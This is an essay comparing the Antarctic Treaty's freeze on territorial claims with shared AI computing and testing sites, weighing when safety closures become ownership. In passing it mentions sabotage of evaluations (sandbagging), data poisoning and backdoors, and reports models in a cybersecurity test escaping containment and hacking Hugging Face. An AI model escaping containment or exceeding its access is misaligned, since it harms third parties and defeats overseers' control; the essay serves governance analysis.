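# The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims as a model for reserving shared AI compute and testing sites for safety work

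## When does keeping others out for safety become ownership?

The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in 1959, reserves the land and ice shelves south of 60° south for peaceful purposes, especially science. Seven states claim territory in that area. Article IV leaves those claims as they were, so a state can run a research station for decades, and restrict what others do around it, without gaining or losing any title to the land.

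A related difficulty arises when several parties share a large computing site for training and testing AI models. Safety may require one party to close part of the site to the others, and that party can come to own the closed part in practice, though not formally. No developed proposal appears to apply Article IV to AI sites, so any comparison has to draw on Antarctic practice, the dispute about safety zones on the Moon, and what AI developers and governments already do.

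### A shared site with a closed hall

In an invented case, five mid-sized states pay equal shares for a data centre in one of them. All five hold stock in the company that owns the building and the chips, and a national laboratory from one of the other four runs the centre under contract. In the second year, the laboratory closes one of the four machine halls to everyone else so its staff can test whether a new model can help an attacker break into a power grid or design a pathogen. They expect to need six weeks. Eighteen months later the hall is still closed, though no shares have changed hands and nobody has amended the contract. The other members are still paying, the laboratory's own government reads the results first, and only the laboratory's engineers know how to run the tests.

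States have reasons to enter an arrangement of this kind. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of middle-ranking states build advanced AI together, because few of them could do it alone. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Cost is another reason to cooperate. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expect the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP.

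Frontier compute is computing capacity large enough to train or fully test the most capable models. In practice, this means hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, with the power and cooling to run them. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for the developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Operators can divide a site of that size among several users, so they can also close one part while the rest keeps working.

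An evaluation site is a facility, or a secured connection to a model held elsewhere, that testers use to examine models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence institute RUSI with support from Google, describes a dangerous-capability test as a check on whether a model could enable large-scale harm before its developer adds safety measures. Testers therefore often want a version that does not refuse harmful requests. That version may be considerably more dangerous than the product that later goes on sale.

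### What exclusion protects, and what it costs

Protective exclusion means keeping others out of a place or resource, or limiting what they do there, on the grounds that their presence would cause harm. For an AI site, the harm people mention first is theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could also remove the safeguards and pass the result on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025, but warned that data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

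The nearest thing to a precedent is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. The leak is an argument against handing out copies, but a weaker argument against letting a partner use a model that stays where it is. Sharing a building still carries some risk, and Lawfare advises companies that handle frontier systems to find out who else uses their data centre.

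If test questions leak, a developer may train a model on them, by accident or on purpose, and the model's score then reflects memory. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer might also train the model to fail those questions so that it looks harmless. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but a much weaker reason to close the computing site, because the questions fit on a memory stick and can be protected separately.

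The results can be hazardous too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that testers with deep access learn how to get past a model's safeguards and where its filters fail, which an attacker would want to know. The problem is more serious between rival states. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) treats the danger that joint safety work will advance harmful capabilities as varying by research area, which suggests that a blanket rule, open or closed, would be wrong for some areas.

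Finally, an outsider with enough access might interfere with a test by poisoning the training data or planting a hidden backdoor, and the change would stay in the model for every later user. Isolation also protects outsiders from the test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, to complete their task, models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped a closed environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that internet access had been limited for safety.

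That incident makes a strong case for tighter containment. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, also concluded from it that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and he called for broad access for defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because cutting a test off from the internet doesn't require keeping a partner's inspectors out of the building, and the incident is no reason to exclude them.

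In the invented case, the four excluded governments lose machine time they have paid for, and they also lose knowledge. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testers with little access are more likely to miss dangerous abilities, and that governments and the public then have less reason to trust the developer's assurances. Testers also need enough time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The four governments would have to accept one laboratory's word on whether a model is dangerous, and they could not repeat the test. Their engineers would also not learn how to run one. This lack of experience would matter more over time, because after a year or two the laboratory could truthfully report that nobody else is competent to take over.

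### Sovereignty, property, control and priority

In everyday talk, saying that someone "has" a data centre can mean several different things. Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its territory, and in the invented case only the host state has it. Property is legal title to the building and the chips, which the joint company holds. Physical control is the ability to unlock the door, cut the power or cancel a login, and the laboratory has it. Priority of use means going first in the queue for the machines. It may rest only on a scheduling rule, and the laboratory has acquired it for one of the four halls.

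At some AI computing sites, the owner and the user are already different companies. Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as the owner of the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates and OpenAI as its user. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, and its competitor Anthropic uses it.

A data centre stands on one state's territory, usually undisputed, and that state can regulate what happens there. Other states may also have jurisdiction, since international law lets a state regulate its nationals abroad, including companies. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, used this principle to estimate how far American law might reach. They catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024, and found that US companies operated 48% of them by investment value. Another estimate puts 54% of the world's computing capacity inside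 the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives a potential reach of about 76% of that capacity.

The figure is rough because it uses money as a stand-in for computing power and because more than a third of the investment had no identifiable operator. Richardson and colleagues also stress that a legal claim to regulate a site is not the same as control over it, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments involved.

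Most data centres in the sample had private owners, but nearly all the supercomputers belonged to governments or public-private partnerships. A site that five states paid for would probably be owned more like the supercomputers. Either way, someone owns the site. Locking strangers out of a wholly owned building is an ordinary property right. The difficulty starts when the people kept out have a share in the site or a promise of access to it. A shared site becomes a reserved site once the parties or the operator set all or part of it aside for stated users or purposes.

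Antarctica has no agreed starting point on ownership. Australia's claim is the largest, and only four other countries accept it. Marie Byrd Land, some 1.6 million square kilometres, has no claimant at all. Article IV leaves the dispute over title unsettled, but title to a data centre is normally not in dispute. A similar rule for data centres would therefore have to cover other rights. It would protect the shares, votes and turns on the machines that each party had before the closure, and it would deny the operator any new right based on having controlled the data hall.

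The comparison can still be useful despite so large a difference. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that such analogies can help even without close similarity. It is useful to learn that a rule that worked in one field would fail in the other. The same should hold for analogies to the Antarctic Treaty.

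### Six questions for any closure

De facto appropriation is lasting, exclusive control of a shared place or resource without legal title to it. The laboratory in the invented case has come close to this without any obvious bad faith. A long closure can amount to appropriation even when its safety purpose is real, because the other members still lose their machine time. In this case, the party that benefits from the closure is also the only judge of its purpose. However, treating every exclusion of a co-owner as appropriation would make it impossible to run a sensitive test at a shared site.

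Between those positions, whether a safety closure becomes ownership depends on how the parties arrange it. Six questions help distinguish the cases, and they apply equally to a polar station, a lunar landing site or a data center.

1. Who decides on the exclusion? The laboratory decided alone. A vote of the five members, or of the members other than the laboratory's own state, would have made the same closure a joint act. Urgent cases are harder, since a vote takes time, but an operator could act first and seek approval within days.

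2. What harm does it prevent? "Safety" is too broad an answer. Theft of weights, leaked questions, hazardous results and interference call for different measures, and an excluder who cannot say which of them is at issue has not yet given a reason.

3. How narrow is it? The laboratory could have withheld the results, cut the hall's network links or barred visitors from one room. Charnock and colleagues describe many measures short of exclusion, among them interfaces that let testers study a model without receiving its weights, accounts that expire, escorts, and reading rooms for sensitive documents. They think such measures can probably contain the security risks, though some of the technical tools remain too inefficient for very large computations. Where a lesser measure would do, complete exclusion needs a further justification.

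4. When does it end? Hurel and colleagues list among the security risks an outsider's access that stays open after the authorised period. A closure can outlast its purpose in the same way, and it needs an expiry date for the same reason that a visitor's login does. Duration weighs more heavily on machines than on land: Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a hall that reopens after eighteen months reopens in a world where the largest site is about six times bigger.

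5. Who can check it? Someone outside the laboratory has to be able to confirm that the danger is real and that the hall is running tests, and not, for instance, training a commercial model. The checker then needs to see some of what the closure is meant to hide. A few inspectors whom all five members trust could do this without spreading the findings widely. If the laboratory will admit nobody, the other members cannot tell a protective closure from a convenient one.

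6. What does the excluder gain? It may be machine time, skill, an early look at the results, or bargaining power. The operator is not the only party to watch here. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a host state can acquire leverage over those who depend on a site, because moving it would cost so much. Rivals notice gains of this kind even when the safety case is good. In the literature that Hatz reviews, one explanation for the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, is that Moscow saw in it an attempt to make US dominance permanent. A gain does not prove that the safety reason is false. It does give the excluder a motive to prolong the closure, and the laboratory could weaken that motive by repaying the lost hours in the other three halls and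 training the other members' engineers to run the tests.

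## How Article IV froze the claims to Antarctica

In Antarctica, states feared that their rivals would gain title to the land. In the early twentieth century, a state could acquire unowned land by claiming it and then occupying it effectively, which meant taking possession and governing continuously from within the territory. No state governed any part of Antarctica in that way. *At the Brink of Doomsday*, a study of how international law handles territorial disputes, describes how the claimants argued for a lower standard. They maintained that in Antarctica's climate, exploration, a physical marker or a research station might be enough. If a station could count as evidence of sovereignty, other states had reason to object to it regardless of the research done there.

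### Seven claims and two reservations

Britain made the first claim, in 1908, and France, Norway, Chile, Argentina, Australia and New Zealand followed. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap around the Antarctic Peninsula, which points towards South America. Argentina and Chile regarded the area as a natural extension of their own territory. Britain answered that it had discovered much of the area first.

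The United States recognised none of these claims. In 1924 its Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, held that discovery and a formal taking of possession gave no valid title without actual settlement. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) reports that the government nevertheless spent two decades preparing a possible claim. Muntean was the State Department's senior adviser on Antarctica until 2023. From 1934 American diplomats reserved whatever rights the country or its citizens might have on the continent. In 1938 Secretary of State Cordell Hull advised the explorer Lincoln Ellsworth to claim new land for the United States as a private citizen, but refused to put the advice in writing, which left the government free to adopt or disown the claim.

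A basis of claim is a past act that a state could use to support a claim it has not yet made, such as the flights of the American naval officer Richard Byrd. According to a newspaper report of the time, the National Library of New Zealand's *America's Claims*, the director of the American Geographical Society said in December 1929 that Byrd's latest flight had put the United States in a position to claim 35,000 square miles just outside New Zealand's sector. The Soviet Union later took the same position as the United States, recognising no claims but reserving the right to make one. Other states without claims also rejected the existing ones.

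Small acts therefore drew official protests. In 1934 the British ambassador complained to Washington that American explorers had opened a post office, used American stamps and failed to apply for a wireless licence in territory that Britain and New Zealand considered theirs. By the 1950s the disputes had become physical. In 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay, on the Peninsula, fired warning shots over the heads of a British party trying to set up a station. The next year an Argentine expedition put up a hut near a British base on Deception Island, and Britain sent a warship with fifteen marines and two policemen, who dismantled the hut and arrested its two occupants. In May 1955 Britain took its case against Argentina and Chile to the International Court of Justice. Both countries refused to accept the court's jurisdiction, so the court dropped the case without deciding how the law of occupation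 applied to Antarctica.

### What the negotiators feared and traded

In 1948 the United States proposed a joint arrangement for Antarctica, and every claimant except Britain and New Zealand rejected it immediately. Ten years later all seven claimants accepted an American invitation to negotiate. Muntean gives two reasons for the change, both specific to Antarctica. The first was the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month programme of worldwide research in 1957 and 1958. The governments had agreed that nothing they did in Antarctica during the programme, including building stations, would affect the claims. Twelve states had set up more than fifty stations by its end, so they had in effect tried the rule before they signed the treaty. The second was a proposal by Julio Escudero, a Chilean, that the claimants keep their claims but refrain from enforcing them.

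Governments signed the Antarctic Treaty more out of fear than hope of gain. In *Fifty years on*, a reflection on the treaty, the historian Beck argues that they had little wish to put weapons in Antarctica themselves and mainly wanted to deny their Cold War rivals an advantage. In October 1959 *The New York Times* warned of Soviet launching pads there that could threaten the whole southern hemisphere. The missiles and submarines of the time made this far-fetched, but officials read such articles. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs in the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, pointed to a "fear of chaos" over the claims. He thought the parties gained little from the treaty and signed because of what they stood to lose without it.

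The treaty required concessions from each group. The claimants could no longer strengthen their claims by further occupation and had to let foreign scientists work in their sectors. The United States and the Soviet Union put off any claims of their own. States with no claims had to accept that seven others would keep asserting theirs. In exchange, they all got a continent without military bases, where the voting parties could inspect one another's stations.

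President Eisenhower invited the Soviet Union despite the concerns of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Americans reasoned that the Russians already had stations in Antarctica, and "failure to invite them would not cause them to leave". Delegates from the twelve states held sixty secret meetings before the six-week final conference. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1960 by 66 votes to 21. Its opponents distrusted the Soviet Union and regretted that the United States had not claimed land first.

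### Article IV, clause by clause

Article IV freezes claims to Antarctica by leaving existing positions as they were, barring new claims and giving activity under the treaty no effect on sovereignty. Paragraph 1 covers what a state concedes by signing, and paragraph 2 covers what it can gain afterwards. The wording below comes from the National Archives of Australia's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959).

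Under paragraph 1(a), nothing in the treaty counts as a renunciation of "previously asserted rights of or claims to territorial sovereignty". Without this clause, a claimant that opened its sector to foreign scientists might have seemed to be giving up its claim. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban national appropriation because there were no existing claims to accommodate.

Paragraph 1(b) protects a basis of claim from "diminution" as well as renunciation. The extra word is useful because a basis of claim is vaguer than a claim and could shrink without anybody giving it up. The clause also covers the activities of a state's nationals, so it preserves whatever legal value the journeys of Byrd and Ellsworth had, without establishing that they had any.

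Under paragraph 1(c), signing the treaty does not prejudice a state's position on whether to recognize any other state's claim or basis of claim. The United States could therefore sign without conceding that Australia owns the sector it claims, and Australia conceded nothing by accepting the American signature.

Under the first sentence of paragraph 2, acts that take place while the treaty is in force cannot be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying a claim", and they create no rights of sovereignty. "Asserting" covers a state trying to base a claim on a new station. "Supporting" covers a claimant trying to strengthen an old claim by building on the land. "Denying" protects a claimant that has stayed away, since a rival cannot cite its own presence as proof that the claimant has lost control.

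The second sentence of paragraph 2 bars any new claim, "or enlargement of an existing claim", while the treaty is in force. Under the rule on conduct alone, the United States could have accepted that its new stations did not support a claim and still announced one based on Byrd's earlier flights.

The two sentences also treat time differently. The rule on conduct covers acts that take place while the treaty is in force, but the ban on new claims applies only during that period. Read literally, this means that if the treaty ended, states could make claims again but could not base them on stations they had run under it. Governments would probably not respect that distinction in a scramble for land.

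| Provision | What a claimant keeps | What a potential claimant keeps | What a non-claimant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(a): no renunciation | Its claim | Any rights it has already asserted | No claim to protect |
| 1(b): no loss of a basis of claim | Earlier acts that support its claim | Earlier acts on which it could found a claim | Any earlier acts it might one day rely on |
| 1(c): recognition | Its freedom to accept or reject rival claims | Its refusal to recognise any claim | The same refusal |
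| 2, first sentence: conduct has no effect | A claim that foreign stations cannot weaken | Its existing basis, which new stations cannot improve | Freedom to work in a claimed sector without supporting the claim |
| 2, second sentence: no new claims | Its claim at its existing size | Its basis of claim, which it cannot turn into a claim for now | Protection against further claims |

One dispute has seriously tested what Article IV means by "enlargement" of a claim. Coastal states can apply to a United Nations commission to confirm rights over the seabed beyond 200 nautical miles, and in 2004 Australia submitted data that included the seabed off its Antarctic sector. Some treaty parties thought this might breach Article IV. In *Antarctica as a Model for Global Peace* (Werner, Cavalcanti and Aguas, 2025), Tony Press and Bruno Arpi recount Australia's reply that the seabed rights came with its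 existing claim, so describing them enlarged nothing, and that the law of the sea set a deadline for the data. Australia then asked the commission not to consider the Antarctic part, which left its position on record and let the other parties avoid a ruling on it.

### Forty years on another state's claim

Suppose one treaty party claims a sector, and a second party, which has never recognised the claim, builds a station there in 1985. The second party does so without asking anyone's permission and stays for forty years.

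Without the treaty, forty years of open occupation would have been useful evidence of title for the newcomer, particularly if the claimant had never protested, but under Article IV it counts for nothing. The newcomer gains no new right to the ground, and any basis of claim it had before the treaty is no stronger. The claimant's position is no weaker, and it doesn't need to protest or send marines to protect it. But the claimant can't strengthen its claim either, for example by sending a magistrate to the station or selling its own postage stamps there. A court deciding in 2025 who owned the ground would have to disregard the station and look at the evidence from before June 23, 1961, when the treaty came into force.

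Article IV deals only with sovereignty, however, so the newcomer still owns its buildings, decides who sleeps in them and occupies ground that nobody else can now build on. The article sets no limit on how long the newcomer may stay and gives the claimant no right to make it leave.

### What the freeze leaves open

All seven claimants still maintain their claims. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, restated his country's claim in a speech that the Russian broadcaster Vesti commented on in September 2026, in *США и Россия едины в своей позиции по Антарктиде* ("The US and Russia are united in their position on Antarctica") (Теляшев, 2026). The claims have not gained wider acceptance over time, and Muntean notes that only other claimants support any of them.

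National laws also still conflict. Under Article VIII, inspectors, exchanged scientists and their accompanying staff answer only to their own state for what they do in the course of their work. For everyone else, each party keeps its own view of who has jurisdiction. If a cook at the newcomer's station assaults a colleague, the claimant can maintain that its criminal law applies because the ground belongs to it, and the newcomer can apply its own law because the cook is its citizen. The treaty requires them to consult immediately but does not determine which of them is right.

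The freeze binds only the treaty's 58 parties. Most states have therefore made no promise about Antarctica, although the parties have undertaken to make appropriate efforts to stop anyone from acting against the treaty's principles. Private persons are not parties either. Big Think reports that in 2001 Travis McHenry, an American naval intelligence specialist, took this as a loophole and founded "Westarctica" in Marie Byrd Land, with a flag, a currency and a grand duke. The episode is harmless because a private declaration does not create a state's sovereignty, but a claim by a government outside the treaty would be more serious.

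Finally, the parties can change the treaty or leave it. The Consultative Parties, the states that vote at the meetings governing Antarctica, can amend it at any time if they all agree. Since 1991 any one of them has also been able to call a review conference, where a majority that includes most of the Consultative Parties can approve an amendment. If the amendment has not come into force two years later, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect after two more years. Leaving this way therefore takes at least four years from the end of the conference. A government that wanted to leave sooner might simply announce its departure, and the others could not take it to the International Court of Justice without its consent.

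The treaty has no expiry date, though people have often given it one. Beck found that even Paul Daniels, a leading figure in the negotiations, later wrote that it would last thirty years. When those thirty years ended in 1991, the Consultative Parties issued a declaration praising the treaty. The date now most often given is 2048, which *At the Brink of Doomsday* mistakenly treats as an expiry date for the whole system. As Muntean explains, that year comes from the separate environmental protocol of 1991, and it is when the procedure for amending the protocol's ban on mining changes.

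### The proposal to claim Marie Byrd Land

In March 2026 Declan Ganley, chairman of the satellite company Rivada Networks, proposed that the United States claim Marie Byrd Land by July 4, the 250th anniversary of American independence. In *From Alaska to Antarctica*, an article in The American Mind, he stressed the value of polar ground stations for satellite networks and the region's possible minerals. He also warned that Russia and China plan to build there and could turn their presence into control, as China did on reefs in the South China Sea.

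The treaty did not require the United States to give up its basis of claim, and the United States expressly reserved it. Ganley infers from this that the treaty halted existing claims but left unclaimed land open. The South African news site Daily Maverick replied by citing the second sentence of paragraph 2, which bans new claims. The ban makes no exception for unclaimed land, and the treaty applies everywhere south of 60° south. The ban would also have almost no effect on Ganley's reading, since the unclaimed sector is the most obvious place for a new claim.

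The wording of Article IV also counts against a better argument for the proposal, which is that an American claim would not be "new" because its basis dates from the 1920s and paragraph 1(b) preserves that basis. Paragraph 1 names claims and bases of claim separately throughout, and a potential claimant would have to turn a basis into a claim to make a new one.

Ganley soon published a second version in *The Wall Street Journal*, which argued that the treaty did not "permanently bar" future claims on previously unclaimed land. This is correct, since the ban lasts only as long as the treaty is in force. But because the treaty is still in force, the argument supports leaving it before claiming land and does not show that a claim in July 2026 would be lawful.

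Muntean warned in 2025 that leaving the treaty could make Antarctica harder for the United States to reach. American flights and ships go through Chile and New Zealand, which are both claimants and might not help a country that threatened their interests. Other states could also reinforce their claims or make new ones. The United States would then have to defend its own sector and would lose free access to the rest. It would also gain little in practice. Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic politics, told Daily Maverick that the United States has long had a substantial yearly presence in the unclaimed sector through its research on the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers. It could build a remote ground station there for peaceful purposes without claiming territory.

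Ganley's fear of creeping control is partly reasonable, because Article IV cannot stop a base from becoming useful or hard to remove. But it has prevented Russia's 45-year-old Russkaya base in Marie Byrd Land from giving Russia any title. The South China Sea had no comparable rule to make new construction legally worthless. A claim that breached the treaty would be an odd remedy, because it would weaken the rule that denies Russia and China title to the ground under their stations. In September, two months after the proposed date, Теляшев quoted the journalist Sergei Brilyov as saying that Washington and Moscow still agreed in recognising no territorial claims.

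### Why the freeze has lasted

Most legal and political scholars explain the freeze by self-interest. When the states signed, two kilometres of ice hid whatever minerals the continent had, and any state that pressed a claim risked a confrontation with both superpowers. *At the Brink of Doomsday* accepts this but argues that the states also had a legal duty to cooperate. In its view, none of them could lawfully impose its own answer, because several had plausible claims and the law of occupation was unsettled, and the United Nations Charter required them to respect one another as equals and seek a peaceful settlement.

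The duty can't explain much by itself. It already applied in 1948, when most of the claimants turned down the American plan, and in 1952, when the Argentines fired over British heads. *At the Brink of Doomsday* itself lists places where states have settled territorial disputes by force despite the same duty, including Crimea. The changes between 1948 and 1958 were practical. The Soviets set up stations in Antarctica, a trial of the rule succeeded, and governments found a formula that spared them all from publicly backing down.

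Self-interest is a stronger explanation, but it does not by itself explain why the freeze survived when states' interests shifted. Britain and Argentina fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. According to Press and Arpi in Werner and colleagues' volume, the two countries kept up scientific exchanges throughout, and neither used its Antarctic claim to advance its position in the war. At the end of the decade, Australia and France refused to ratify a mining convention that all the Consultative Parties had agreed. The parties then negotiated a ban on mining in less than two years. One explanation is that Article IV changed each state's interests. A claimant loses no legal ground by waiting, and it would expose its claim to every rival if it brought the treaty down. A legal duty may also have helped by giving governments a respectable reason to wait. This account fits the evidence best,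 though it is hard to test with only one case.

The freeze postponed the dispute over who owned Antarctica, which the negotiators never set out to decide. Critics can fairly object that no claim is any closer to a decision than in 1959, and that the old quarrels would return with more states involved if the treaty collapsed. Daily Maverick (2025) called the treaty the only legal barrier to a new colonial land grab. The German Marshall Fund's *Polar Apposites* sees no imminent breakdown but expects more pressure if mining or military uses become practical. Muntean reports that no party has made a new claim since signing. The postponement has still been worthwhile, because more than six decades have passed without a territorial war. Press and Arpi doubt that governments could negotiate comparable terms today.

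The objection has more force where the shared resource is already valuable, as the history of Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago, shows. Under an 1872 arrangement, anyone could hunt, mine or settle there and no state could claim it. This worked until companies found coal around 1900 and began to quarrel over mines, with no authority that could register or enforce a title. After the First World War, states accepted Norwegian sovereignty over the islands on condition that other parties' nationals could work there on equal terms with Norwegians. Antarctica avoided the same trouble partly because mining was impractical and then illegal. A shared AI computing site would have no such protection, since its members would compete for machine time from the first day. The Svalbard settlement, with one acknowledged sovereign and guaranteed access for the others, may be a closer model than a freeze on claims.

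## What an Antarctic station gives the state that runs it

Under the claim freeze, a station can't strengthen a country's claim to territory, yet governments keep building them. China opened its fifth in February 2024, on Inexpressible Island in the Ross Sea. Only Argentina, Chile and Russia have more, according to *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS by the diplomat who led an American inspection of the site in 2020. A station offers practical benefits, such as shelter, a runway and years of data from one place. It also has political value, because research in Antarctica can earn a state a vote in the meetings that make the continent's rules, and states with a vote can inspect other countries' stations.

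### Building without permission

Article II continues the freedom of scientific investigation that applied during the International Geophysical Year. A state therefore needs no other state's consent to build a station, even on land another state claims. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* explains that no international body has to approve the plan either. The builder must circulate a study of the environmental effects and hear comments on it, but the other parties cannot forbid the project.

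China circulated its first draft study for a station on Inexpressible Island in 2014. In a revised 2018 draft, it moved the planned site two kilometres after reassessing the likely effect on a penguin colony. By then Chinese crews had put up a temporary summer base in about three weeks, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* (2020). The final study followed in October 2021.

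Running a station doesn't entitle a state to a buffer zone around it. South Korea opened its Jang Bogo station in 2014 about two kilometres from Germany's Gondwana station and about seven kilometres across the inlet from an Italian station.

Article III limits how much of its research a state can keep to itself. The parties exchange research plans, scientists and results, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", and each state judges for itself what is feasible. Australian inspectors found no international scientific work at the two Chinese sites they visited in 2020. They attributed this to one base being new and unfinished and the other being a small summer camp 520 kilometres inland.

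Article VIII keeps exchanged scientists under their own state's law, so hosting them gives the operator no jurisdiction over them. But the operator decides who gets a bed, a meal or a helicopter seat, which gives it considerable power over them when there is no other shelter.

Working in a place also helps a state propose limits on what others do there. The Odessa Journal's *Antarctic Treaty backing for Ukraine-led protected sites* reports that in May 2026 the Consultative Parties backed a Ukrainian plan for a specially protected area in Collins Bay, near Ukraine's Vernadsky station. The plan covers five sites with unusual mosses and bird colonies, partly to protect them from growing tourism. It does not give Ukraine control of the bay. The other Consultative Parties had to agree to the plan, and visitors get entry permits from their own governments.

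### How inspection works

Under Article VII, each Consultative Party may appoint its own nationals as observers. It must give the other Consultative Parties their names but need not say where they are going. The observers can visit any part of Antarctica at any time and inspect stations, equipment, and any ships or aircraft loading or unloading there. They can also inspect from the air. The environmental protocol gives them access to the records it requires stations to keep. Half of the treaty's 58 parties have no vote and so cannot carry out inspections.

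American negotiators insisted that a state be able to inspect alone, because they had found multinational inspections difficult during the Korean War. Inspectors usually give notice before they arrive. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) attributes this habit to concern for the inspectors' safety. The American team of 2020 gave the three stations it inspected about 36 hours' notice. It did not notify New Zealand, which claims the area, and so made the point that a claim is no obstacle to inspection.

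Inspectors send their report to the state they visited, which may comment. The report and any comments then go to all the parties, the next annual meeting considers them, and they become public. The inspected state need not act on the report's recommendations. In the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), Argentina stressed that a recommendation expresses only the inspecting party's opinion. Britain and France suggested that inspected states report back after two or three years. *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, calls the continent "self-policing" because each state applies its own laws to its own activities.

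The treaty's secretariat had counted 60 inspections by early 2024, the latest in February 2020. Australia carried out another in December 2023 and the United States one in January 2026, for a total of at least 62. Muntean (2026), in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, calls the January inspection the United States' sixteenth, but the secretariat had already recorded 17. One inspection can cover many sites, and Britain's eight covered 138.

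Twelve states took part in inspections in the first three decades and 22 in the next three, but China has inspected only twice, in 1990 and 2015. The visits are unevenly spread. Australian and American teams each inspected Jang Bogo and Inexpressible Island within about five weeks in early 2020. France's Dumont d'Urville station went from 1995 to 2023 without an inspection, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. The 2017 working paper listed no inspection of Russkaya, the Russian base in the unclaimed sector.

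### Australia's visits to six stations

In January and February 2020, four Australian officials inspected six stations belonging to five countries. They were the head of Australia's Antarctic agency, a foreign ministry lawyer, a policy adviser and a field leader. Australia had sent the other parties the inspectors' names on December 20, sixteen days before the first visit.

| Station | Operator | Date in 2020 | What the team met |
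|---|---|---|---|
| Jang Bogo | South Korea | January 5 | First inspection; a full tour, including a control room with pictures from 47 cameras |
| Inexpressible Island | China | January 5 | First inspection; 21 people, six of them scientists, in an unfinished base |
| Gondwana | Germany | January 7 | Locked and empty; the team saw the outside and looked through windows |
| Taishan | China | January 17 | First inspection; snow hid the fuel storage |
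| Molodezhnaya | Russia | January 25 to February 2 | A mostly disused complex with decaying buildings and waste |
| Mount Vechernyaya | Belarus | January 27 | First inspection; a well-designed station with a small footprint |

The inspectors depended heavily on other countries, including one they were inspecting. An American plane took them to Antarctica, and the Italian programme supplied beds and helicopters for the first three visits. At Molodezhnaya, the Russians fed and housed them for more than a week because bad weather kept them from leaving.

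The team found that every station it visited complied with the treaty, including the ban on military activity. In the Australian Antarctic Program's *Travel 10 000km across Antarctica by podcast*, a team member later said that no part of any station had been closed to them. That overstates the access they had at Gondwana.

The inspectors' main criticism concerned Molodezhnaya, once the Soviet Union's largest Antarctic station, which covers an area of about four kilometres by three. A small summer crew was using about six buildings and trying to stabilise or remove the rest. The inspectors called the clean-up a priority and judged the crew far too small for it. Australia had reported similar problems after flying over the station in 2010, so a decade of publicity had evidently not fixed them. South Korea sent minor corrections to its part of the report, while China and Germany sent no comments.

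### What inspectors can miss

A short visit shows what is on a site that day. Argentina pointed out in the 2017 working paper that such visits are unlikely to detect damage that builds up over years. Equipment with both civilian and military uses is a bigger difficulty, because an inspector can photograph an antenna without learning what passes through it or who reads the data. The Soufan Center (2026) cites reports that four Chinese stations can support BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, and that the ground station on Inexpressible Island might collect signals from Australia and New Zealand.

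Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic politics, told Daily Maverick that there is only "weak" evidence of Chinese or Russian military intelligence gathering, and that nearly all the allegations come from right-wing think tanks. He is right that being able to gather intelligence at a station doesn't prove that a state does so, but a clean inspection can't rule it out, and neither could more inspections of the same kind. Inspectors in an AI data hall would have a similar problem, because the same chips can test a model or train one.

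Advance reports could fill some of the gaps. The treaty requires states to give notice of their expeditions, stations and military personnel, and since 2012 they have agreed to do this through a shared electronic system. By the 2023 meeting, only ten of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Hardly any state reports its military personnel and equipment. In Hiroshima the parties adopted a resolution urging one another to use the system more, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026).

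### Markers of sovereignty and tickets to a vote

Critics say that states build stations to mark territory or gain a vote, and use science as a pretext. The territorial motive is most plausible for states with claims. Argentina and Chile have the most stations, and both have carried out all their inspections inside the areas they claim. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay so that her child would be born there, and she gave birth to a son in January 1978.

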